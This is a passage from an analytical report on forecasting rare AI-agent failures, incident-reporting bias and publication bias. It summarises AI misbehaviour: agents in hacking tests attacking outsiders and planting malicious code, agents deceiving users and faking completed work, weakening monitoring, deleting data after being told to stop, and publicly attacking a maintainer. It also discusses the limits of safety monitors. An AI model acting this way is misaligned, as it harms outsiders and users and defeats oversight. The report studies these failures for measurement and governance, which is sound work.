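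So the figure of 1 in 500 has to come from somewhere else. An engineer might estimate it barrier by barrier. Monitoring might miss 1 precursor in 10, the agent might have access to something valuable in 1 of every 10 missed cases, and the damage might pass $100 million in 1 of every 5 of those. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1 in 500. But the product is right only if each figure is estimated for cases where the earlier barriers have failed. An agent capable enough to fool the monitor may also be better than average at getting that access, in which case 1 in 10 is too low for the second step.

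The forecaster must also assume that she has found all the precursors, that their number will stay at 20 a year, and that every serious failure starts with an event of the kind she counts. Her calculation would omit a ruinous trade by a trading agent that had worked normally until then.

It is also hard to decide what to count. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI testing organisation METR, scores cases for overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and for deception. It includes 25 cases with elements of both, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. A forecaster could use either number as the count of precursors, but should pair the 5 with a higher escalation rate because that count excludes the mildest cases. Combining the count of 25 with an escalation rate estimated from the worst cases would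 make the forecast too high.

### The missing denominator

METR's list doesn't give a rate, because it records incidents but not all the occasions when agents behaved well. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that this missing denominator is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, the count alone can't show whether systems are failing more often, people are getting better at noticing or reporting failures, or use has doubled.

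As IIHS points out, US driverless car companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for its competitors. Santoro is therefore too generous in treating driverless cars as the one exception on the grounds that regulators can divide crashes by miles.

Elsewhere it is often unclear what to count. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting model outputs, recommendations that a clinician responds to, or patient visits in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same number of injuries could look like a tiny rate or a worrying one, depending on the unit.

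AI agents' failure rate can rise per session while falling per hour of work. Suppose agents cause 10 failures in 1 million sessions one year and 20 failures in 1 million sessions the next, but the average session grows from six minutes to an hour. The rate per session doubles, while the rate per 100,000 hours falls from 10 to 2. A company deciding whether to give an agent a task should probably use the rate for tasks of that length. A forecaster estimating the number of failures in a year can multiply the rate per session by the expected number of sessions, or the rate per hour by the expected number of hours.

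Opportunities are also easy to overcount. The three break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 test runs come to a rate of about 1 in 47,000, if each break-in took a single run. But the model could not have broken into anyone's real systems in runs where it had no way to reach the internet, and including those runs makes the rate look lower than it was.

The formula for forecasting after no events also works if T and t measure exposure instead of time, so it can account for growing use. If agents do ten times as much work per year from 2027 as they did in each of the three clean years, the next four years contain 40 units of exposure, compared with 3 in the past. The forecasts then rise from 8%, 35% and 57% to 23%, 74% and 93%.

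### Last year's models

A failure rate measured on one system may not apply to another. Suppose a company has recorded 300,000 sessions without a serious failure, but only 10,000 of them used its current model (invented figures). If the old and current models are equally safe, the upper bound on the current model's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 sessions. If the old sessions are irrelevant, it is about 1 in 3,300. The company could compromise by counting each old session as a tenth of a new one, which gives about 1 in 13,000, but choosing a tenth is a judgement about how similar the models are.

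Waymo faces the same choice and pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. This is reasonable if the software generally improves, since the older miles then make the current cars look worse than they are. Pooling is riskier for general-purpose agents. A newer model may follow instructions more reliably but also be able to do things its predecessor could not, such as finding an unknown flaw in another company's software. The older model's record then includes no real test of failures that depend on those new abilities.

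The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged it an acceptable risk to give earlier generations of models open internet access during hacking tests. In its *Incident Report* on the events of July 2026, AISI admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Rates from developers and real sessions

Developers can see both failures and sessions, so they are well placed to publish rates. OpenAI has released some figures for coding agents used by its own staff. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did during a task. None triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

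If we assume "tens of millions" means 30 million, the rule of three puts the rate of highest-level alerts below 1 in 10 million. At the same level of use, that would still allow up to three in the next five months. The bound applies to alerts, not to the behaviour they are meant to detect. If the monitor caught only half of the severe cases, the bound on severe behaviour would be 1 in 5 million. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence that it catches what people notice, but people may well miss the same severe cases that the monitor misses.

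Other researchers have found much higher rates for different behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own use. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success, for example by declaring unfinished work done.

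If there were 30 million trajectories, OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts was about 1 in 30,000, so the 1.9% is more than 500 times higher. But an agent can skip a code review without doing anything that OpenAI would escalate to its security team, so the difference does not mean that OpenAI's agents are 500 times safer. Neither source reports how often an unauthorised action leads to very large losses, which is the rate needed to answer the invented question.

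### Ten runs in 122

In a July 2026 test, AISI counted cases of serious misbehaviour over a known number of runs. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In one, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

The measured frequency is 10/122, or 8.2%. Applying the reasoning behind the rule of three from both sides gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. If the true rate were below 4.0%, the chance of seeing 10 or more such runs would be less than 2.5%. If it were above 14.6%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would be less than 2.5%.

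This interval pools the models, but they behaved very differently. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Measured frequency | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
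| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Below 7% |

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they depend on the assumption that no run affects another. But one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. Linked runs provide less information about the rate than the same number of independent runs.

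The larger mistake would be to treat 8.2% as the rate at which agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. The task was a hacking challenge, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. At the same rate, a million ordinary sessions would include 82,000 with attacks on outsiders, but AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

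AISI could learn how much the safeguards matter by repeating the test with the filters on. But if it ran the challenge another 122 times and saw no unsanctioned action, the upper bound on the rate would still be about 2.5%. That bound would be useful for comparing the two set-ups, but it would be far too high to rule out a failure that happens once in a million sessions.

### Extrapolating from small tests

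A developer would need 3 million clean responses to show by counting that a model gives a dangerous response less than once in a million times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets more information from each test. A single response either shows the dangerous behaviour or doesn't, but because a model's responses vary between attempts, each query also has a probability of producing the behaviour, called its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses a thousand times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

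The method is to measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test sample and track how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows. As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous query in every 100 has an elicitation probability of about 1 in a million, or 10^(−6), and the most dangerous in every 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000, or 10^(−4). The tenfold increase in queries has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent falls to 2.67 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the most dangerous in 100,000. An exponent of 1.78 is a probability of about 1 in 60, so a tester who had seen only refusals could predict that wider use would bring queries that work fairly often.

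Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect the highest scores to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

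They use this line to forecast the highest elicitation probability among all queries in a deployment, and the share of queries whose probability exceeds some level. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad response if the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even when every query is fairly safe. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is 86%.

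Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the larger sets. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. Converted from logarithms, the average errors for the chemical and biological requests were:

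| Forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues' method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set level | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad response, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

A minority of very bad forecasts pull the average error up to a factor of 50. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a safety test, overestimates are better than underestimates, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

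Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In an experiment with fewer cases, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword for the substance appeared anywhere in them. The average error in the highest probability fell to a factor of about 1.5.

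Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to an agent exceeding its authority. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Where no set of instructions in the test sample had made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. The forecast of the share of instructions that would make the model choose the bad answer was off by an average factor of 11. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does on open-ended tasks.

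Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sample, while widely used models answer billions of queries. They think the line would extend further, but checking this directly would be too expensive. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which queries were sampled, and the method gives no margin of error for its forecasts.

The method also assumes that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test. They may differ because attackers change their approach when one fails, and users give new models jobs they would not have given the old ones. Developers could reduce this problem by drawing test queries from recent use and updating the forecast during deployment. The forecast would still give only the probability that the model produces a certain kind of output. To forecast a $100 million loss, someone would also have to estimate how often that output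 leads to an action and how often the action gets past every safeguard.

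## How incident reporting distorts the count

Forecasters who estimate a failure rate by counting incidents can include only those that somebody recorded. Many failures of AI agents never reach a public list, and the ones that do are not a random sample, because people are more likely to notice, disclose and record some incidents than others. This reporting bias can make failures look rarer than they are, or make them seem to be increasing when only reporting habits have changed.

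### From a failure to a database entry

Suppose an AI agent at a logistics company finds an employee's password in a file and uses it to enter a payments system it has no permission to use. Before a forecaster can count this, someone has to notice it and recognise that the AI was responsible. The company or a user has to disclose it, and usually a journalist has to write about it. Then someone has to find the story or submit it to a database, where an editor or a piece of software decides whether it meets the definition of an incident. The table follows 1,000 such failures, using invented figures.

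| Filter | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 50% | 500 |
| Recognised as an AI failure | 60% | 300 |
| Disclosed | 20% | 60 |
| Covered by the press | 50% | 30 |
| Submitted or found | 80% | 24 |
| Classified as an incident | 75% | 18 |

The database contains 1.8% of the failures. If a new law raised the disclosure rate from 20% to 60%, the database would have 54 entries instead of 18, even though agents were failing as often as before.

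Some failures are hard to notice because the AI conceals them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects users' reports of misbehaving AI systems. In one, a user asked an agent to start Anthropic's Claude Opus, but the agent couldn't and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. In another, the chatbot Grok spent months describing review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. We know about these cases only because the users eventually found out.

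A person who sees the damage may also blame the wrong cause. In another report, a user asked a Google coding tool to clear a cache, and the tool deleted everything on the drive, including years of photographs. A user less sure of what they had typed might have blamed themselves.

Companies are often best placed to recognise a failure, but they have reasons not to write it down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that courts can force a company to hand over its records, and that an honest account of what went wrong would help opposing lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor says many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which hold some of the same information without describing anything as a harm.

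### What the databases collect

McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms from AI. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant found the first cases by choosing search terms using links that two other people had gathered, then reading relevant results from the first three pages of each Google search. The assistant left out cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had caused no real harm. The last exclusion is a problem for forecasters because a case that caused no real harm can still be a precursor to one that does. The database's own advice is to treat it as a collection of "public incidents" and not of all known ones.

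The database's additions still depend on what its editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. At least 15 involve fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. After seeing reports about Kosovo's election, Atherton had worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

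The same list has 27 cases of scams and impersonation and 25 of political influence, but only 11 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Some of those 11 involve criminals who used AI as a tool, such as a ransomware operator, so a forecaster interested in agents that exceed their authority would have very few cases to work with.

The OECD's incident monitor is much larger, with about 18,700 incidents and hazards, because software collects them from news articles supplied by a service called Event Registry. The monitor also includes a wide range of events. For example, it lists a 5% cut in Barclays' workforce as an AI incident, on the grounds that the bank's use of AI led to the job losses.

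Its entries don't match events one to one either. The Hugging Face break-in has several entries, while OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry based on a report of over 300 incidents. The OECD also observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could happen just because journalists are writing more about AI companies' profits, so it isn't evidence that AI has become safer.

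A third resource, the AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes its reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to sort these reports under five classification schemes. MIT compared eight models with expert reviewers in a pilot study. The automated labels make trends easier to analyse, but any case missing from the database is also missing from the tracker. Because both use the same reports, finding a trend in both does not independently confirm it.

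### Searching X for misbehaving agents

An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files is unlikely to make the news. To find such cases, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) searched posts on X (formerly Twitter) from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as open disobedience.

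The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word associated with scheming or with a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant the evidence was clear and scheming, or something related to it, was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

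| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, scoring at least 5 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. None scored 9. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, which is widely used open-source software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

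The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77. But the researchers had chosen this model from nine because it did best on those posts, so its agreement on new posts may be slightly lower.

Some of the 698 incidents may not be genuine. A user can fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that explains the agent's behaviour. A model's written reasoning can also sound like scheming without reflecting what produced its answer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

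Most of the harm was minor or reversible. One agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had manipulated it, which is less than 0.3% of the invented question's $100 million threshold. Another agent caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service when it decided to delete and rebuild a computing environment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that simple incompetence could explain the most damaging cases involving software and money. This would not matter for the invented question, because an agent can exceed its authorisation through incompetence.

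The study confirms that news-based lists miss most behaviour of this kind, since the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents that CLTR found. CLTR's list is also incomplete, because many developers can't share their employer's transcripts and other users may not realise that what they saw is unusual.

### Did agents start to misbehave more often?

CLTR counted 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to about 53,400, and the number that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. Growth in complaints about AI is therefore too small to explain the rise in incidents. A change of scorer can't explain it either, because the same model scored the posts from every month, and statistical tests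 make chance a very unlikely explanation.

But it doesn't follow that each agent became more likely to misbehave. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = agent sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents that someone posts with good evidence

The number of recorded incidents depends on the number of sessions, the rate of misbehaviour per session, and the share of incidents posted with good evidence. If the number of sessions tripled and the share posted with good evidence rose by 63% (invented figures), there would be 4.9 times as many recorded incidents with no change in how agents behaved.

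The number of screened posts is a weak control for the growth in agent use, because it includes complaints about ordinary chatbots. A chatbot's misleading answer may be impossible to distinguish from a mistake, but an agent that deletes files after its user told it not to leaves a record that could easily score 5. If users moved from chatbots to agents, a larger share of complaints would pass the threshold even if every product behaved as before. This plausibly happened in those months, since OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, came out in November 2025 and several new models designed for agents followed.

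Reporting habits may have changed as well. Someone who has seen a popular post about a disobedient agent will know to keep a screenshot of the ignored instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, changed reporting, more capable models and a greater tendency to misbehave among the possible causes, and they don't claim to know which mattered most.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would ideally divide reports by the number of agent sessions, but public records usually lack that number. Without it, she could follow a single model for several months after its release. If reports per user rose while the model and the amount of work per user stayed the same, people had probably become more willing to report. She could also compare public posts with a developer's internal logs. If the rate of incidents in the logs stayed steady while posts multiplied, the extra posts would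 not be evidence of worse behaviour.

The total number of incidents probably increased, because more people were giving agents more work. The evidence that the average session became more dangerous is much weaker.

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, published figures up to August in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The table lists them beside the figures from the original study.

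| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The number nearly doubled between June and July, but the daily rate had fallen by half between March and June. July's rate of 11.3 a day was a record, though it was about the same as February's and only slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

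That fall is hard to explain if the earlier rise shows agents becoming steadily less reliable. Use of agents is unlikely to have halved between March and June. Users may have lost interest in posting about them, or the search may have caught fewer of the posts. News of the Hugging Face attack in July could then have made people more alert to what their own agents were doing.

The observatory still depends on a narrow group of people. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one exception, an Australian's OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. The other member could easily have lost the place without learning that an AI was involved, so the observatory may be missing similar cases.

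### Delays between the event and the record

Even incidents that eventually become public can take months to do so. The table gives three cases from 2026.

| Case | Event | When those responsible for the AI knew | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | April at the earliest | July, after a review of old test runs | 30 July |
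| An OpenClaw agent tries to delete a researcher's emails | 23 February | At once | On X by 12 March; in the AI Incident Database in June or later |

In the first case, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* gives the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack and OpenAI's discovery. For four days, anyone counting AI incidents could have read about the breach without knowing to include it.

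The Anthropic case took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported the break-ins after Anthropic disclosed them. A forecaster who searched public sources at the end of June would have found no report of the April break-in, and might have taken that absence as evidence that such incidents don't happen.

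The researcher in the third case, who works on AI safety at Meta, repeatedly told the agent to stop. CLTR's study appears to include the same event. Its number in the AI Incident Database is higher than that of an incident dated 4 June, so if the editors assign numbers in order, they added the event more than three months after it happened.

Delays like this are common in the database. Of the first 122 incidents in Atherton's list, 119 have a date. Of those, 78 happened before May 2026, when the period covered by the list began, including 47 that happened before 2026. One is a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Atherton also notes that several important agent incidents from late July were still waiting to be added when he closed the list.

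Companies can also disclose incidents close together even when the incidents happened further apart. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes how Anthropic's disclosure soon followed the news about OpenAI. Meta then announced that one of its agents had broken into servers through a flaw in another company's service, and an OpenAI employee said that troubling incidents had preceded the July attack. One company's disclosure can lead others to search their own records. Counting these cases by disclosure date makes them look like a sudden wave, although the events were more spread out.

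The main consequence for a forecaster is that the latest months always look too quiet. If she knows how quickly entries usually arrive, she can estimate a month's eventual total by dividing the count so far by the share of entries that have normally arrived by then. In the invented table below, that share is 20% after one month, 50% after two and 80% after three.

| Month of event | Entries by the end of July | Share normally in by then | Estimated final count |
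|---|---|---|---|
| May | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| June | 24 | 50% | 48 |
| July | 8 | 20% | 40 |

The raw count falls by 80% from May to July, while the corrected count falls by 20%. The July estimate is the least reliable, because one more entry would raise it by five. It would also be wrong if editors had started working faster, since the correction is based on their past pace.

### Dividing by the share that becomes known

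The correction for delay works only for incidents that will eventually enter the record. Some never will. If a share d of all events becomes known, the simplest correction is:

true rate = observed rate ÷ d

If a database records 20 events a year and d, the share of events it captures, is 0.5, the true rate is 40 a year. If some entries are false, the forecaster should first multiply the count by the share that are genuine. For example, if a database has 200 entries, 80% of them genuine, and captures 40% of all genuine events, the estimate is 200 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 400. These figures are invented.

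For the invented question, 20 precursors a year and an escalation ratio of 1 in 500 gave a 15% chance of a serious failure in four years. Suppose the forecaster now learns that half of all precursors stay hidden, and that she had borrowed the ratio from an engineer's estimate. The calculation becomes:

- 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 precursors a year
- 40 × 1/500 = 0.08 serious failures a year
- 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 expected over four years
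- 1 − e^(−0.32) = 27% chance of at least one

If she had taken the ratio from the same incomplete record, the forecast would stay at 15%, because correcting for the hidden precursors would double their number but halve the estimated risk of each. Suppose the record contains 500 precursors and one serious failure, and that a failure of that size would have become public anyway. If half the precursors were hidden, the true ratio is one serious failure per 1,000 precursors. Forty precursors a year at 1 in 1,000 gives 0.04 serious failures a year, the same as the 20 recorded precursors a year at 1 in 500.

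A forecaster who corrects the number of precursors but not the escalation ratio would therefore make her forecast worse. The same mistake can be larger when she combines two sources. Suppose (again with invented figures) that people record 5% of minor precursors and every serious failure. If there are 10,000 minor precursors and two serious failures, the record will contain 500 precursors and both failures. The escalation ratio will appear to be 1 in 250 when it is 1 in 5,000. If she applied the recorded ratio to a developer's complete internal log, she would overestimate serious failures by a factor of 20.

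Serious failures can also stay hidden, although a loss of $100 million is harder to conceal. If half of the serious failures and half of the precursors were hidden, the recorded ratio between them would be correct, and the chance of a serious failure would be 27%. But the invented question resolves as "yes" only if public evidence appears. The expected number of serious failures that become public would be 0.16, so the chance of a "yes" would again be 15%.

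It is hard to estimate d, the share of failures that appear in the public record. One way is to take a set of failures from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as a developer's internal log or an insurer's claims, and count how many are also in the public record. If 12 of 60 are, d is about 20% for failures of that kind. It may be quite different for other kinds of failure or at other companies.

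Because d is uncertain, a range represents the forecast better than a single figure. In the example with the borrowed ratio, the forecast is 18% if 80% of precursors become known and 55% if only 20% do. A forecaster who can't narrow that range would improve her forecast more by getting better information about reporting than by collecting a longer list of incidents.

### Comparing two lists

When forecasters have only two incomplete lists of incidents, they can estimate the total with a method that ecologists developed to count animals. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the larger the estimated population.

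Suppose one list has 200 incidents, a second has 150, and 30 appear in both (invented figures). The second list contains 30 of the 200 incidents on the first, or 15%. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, there must be 150 ÷ 0.15, or 1,000. The Chapman estimate adjusts this formula slightly, because the simple version tends to be too high when the overlap is small and fails completely when it is zero:

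N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared cases. The estimated total is 201 × 151 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 978 incidents. The two lists contain 320 different incidents, so about a third of the total would be known. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from about 700 to 1,260, and it accounts only for chance in which incidents ended up on which list.

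The larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Lists that use the same news stories break this assumption. If shared sources raised the overlap from 30 to 60, the estimate would fall to about 497, even though the actual number of incidents was the same. The MIT tracker is the extreme case, because it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. If the two lists were identical, the formula would estimate that no incidents were missing from them.

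The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both rely heavily on the press, so an estimate from those two would probably be too low. It would be better to pair either one with CLTR's collection of posts on X, but that collection is not fully independent of them, because incidents that attract a lot of attention on X often reach journalists, as the case of the deleted emails suggests.

Lists can also overlap too little. If one covered only coding agents and the other only household robots, they would share almost nothing and the estimate would be far too high. A researcher should first restrict both lists to the same kind of incident over the same dates, then match the cases by hand, because one event can have very different headlines. Even careful matching can't reveal failures that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as those that companies keep secret.

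### Projecting the record to 2030

Fitting a curve to the yearly number of database entries and extending it to 2030 is easy but can mislead. As an invented example, suppose a database adds 600 incidents in 2026 and an analyst expects that number to grow by 60% a year. She would predict about 3,900 new entries in 2030, 6.6 times as many as in 2026.

Her curve forecasts how many failures the database will record. If the number of agent sessions quadrupled by 2030, a 64% rise in either the failure rate per session or the share of failures recorded would make her forecast correct, as long as the other stayed the same.

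The projection might also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Editors can process only so many cases, and Atherton's three-month total of 148 works out to about 590 a year. If the database's staff didn't grow, entries could level off while failures kept rising. Entries could also jump in a single month if the database switched to automated collection.

A forecast of how many incidents a database will record is still useful for planning how many editors it will need, or for answering a question that the database's count will resolve. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of a $100 million failure, because most recorded incidents are far smaller. If the number of fake celebrity advertisements in the database doubles, forecasters should not double their estimate of the chance that an agent causes a disaster. They would do better to project a narrow category, such as unauthorised actions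 by agents, and to estimate changes in use and reporting separately.

### Reporting laws

New legal duties could change the share of failures that become known during the forecast period. The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If incident reporting for those systems is delayed along with the other duties, the Act may add few reports before then.

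California's SB 53 already requires some incident reports. McGregor notes that the Californian and EU duties cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that no government yet has the means to collect, analyse and share incident data on a large scale. New York's RAISE Act, which concerns developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), the first day of the period covered by the invented question. In June 2026 members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define types of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

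McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because companies are used to reporting those and a shared list of security flaws is less likely to help someone sue the companies. If governments follow this advice, official records will cover break-ins by agents much better than, say, ruinous trades by agents that had valid access to an account. Reports that authorities keep confidential also add nothing to the public record.

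If recorded incidents jump in 2028, a forecaster should check whether the increase came from systems newly subject to a reporting duty. She could compare them with similar systems in places without such a duty. She could also look separately at failures so large that the press would have covered them under any law. If those failures had not increased, better reporting would be the more likely explanation for most of the jump.

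## What published tests and research leave out

A forecaster who distrusts incident databases can turn to published tests, which report both the failures and the number of trials. But she sees only the tests that someone chose to publish. If that choice depended on the results, the published failure rates can be wrong even when every team measured correctly. This publication bias can make a system look more dangerous than it is, because researchers may prefer to publish a striking failure over an uneventful test. It can also make a system look safer than it is, because the company that sells it may prefer to publish reassuring results.

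### One system, a thousand tests

Suppose 1,000 teams each run 100 trials of the same system, which fails in 1% of trials (these figures are invented). By chance, about 366 teams will see no failures, 370 will see one, 185 will see two and 79 will see three or more. The published failure rate depends on which teams publish.

| Teams that publish | Share of all teams | Average published failure rate |
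|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.0% |
| Only those that saw three or more failures | 8% | 3.3% |
| Only those that saw none | 37% | 0% |
| Those that saw none, and those that saw three or more | 45% | 0.6% |

In the second case, readers would overestimate the failure rate more than threefold, and in the third they would think the system never failed, though no team made a mistake. The last row shows that the two kinds of selection don't necessarily cancel out when both are present.

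In the invented question, twenty precursors a year and an escalation rate of 1 in 500 gave a 15% chance of a serious failure in four years. If the forecaster had taken her precursor rate from papers that overstated it by a factor of 3.3, her forecast would have been 41%.

Publication bias distorts results less when tests are large. If many teams each ran 10,000 trials on a system that fails 1% of the time, nearly all of them would measure a rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, so it would hardly matter which ones published. Estimates of rare failure rates are especially prone to this bias because few tests are large enough to catch more than a handful of failures.

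The usual statistical bounds don't correct for selective publication. By the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in 100 trials can put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. But if 1,000 teams each ran 100 trials on a system that fails 5% of the time, about six would see no failures. If only those six published, readers would see six separate tests that all seemed to rule out the true rate.

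One developer can produce the same effect by repeating a test. If a system failed in 1% of trials, a developer who ran the 100 trials five times would have a 90% chance of getting at least one set with no failures to publish.

### Evidence that selection happens in AI

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

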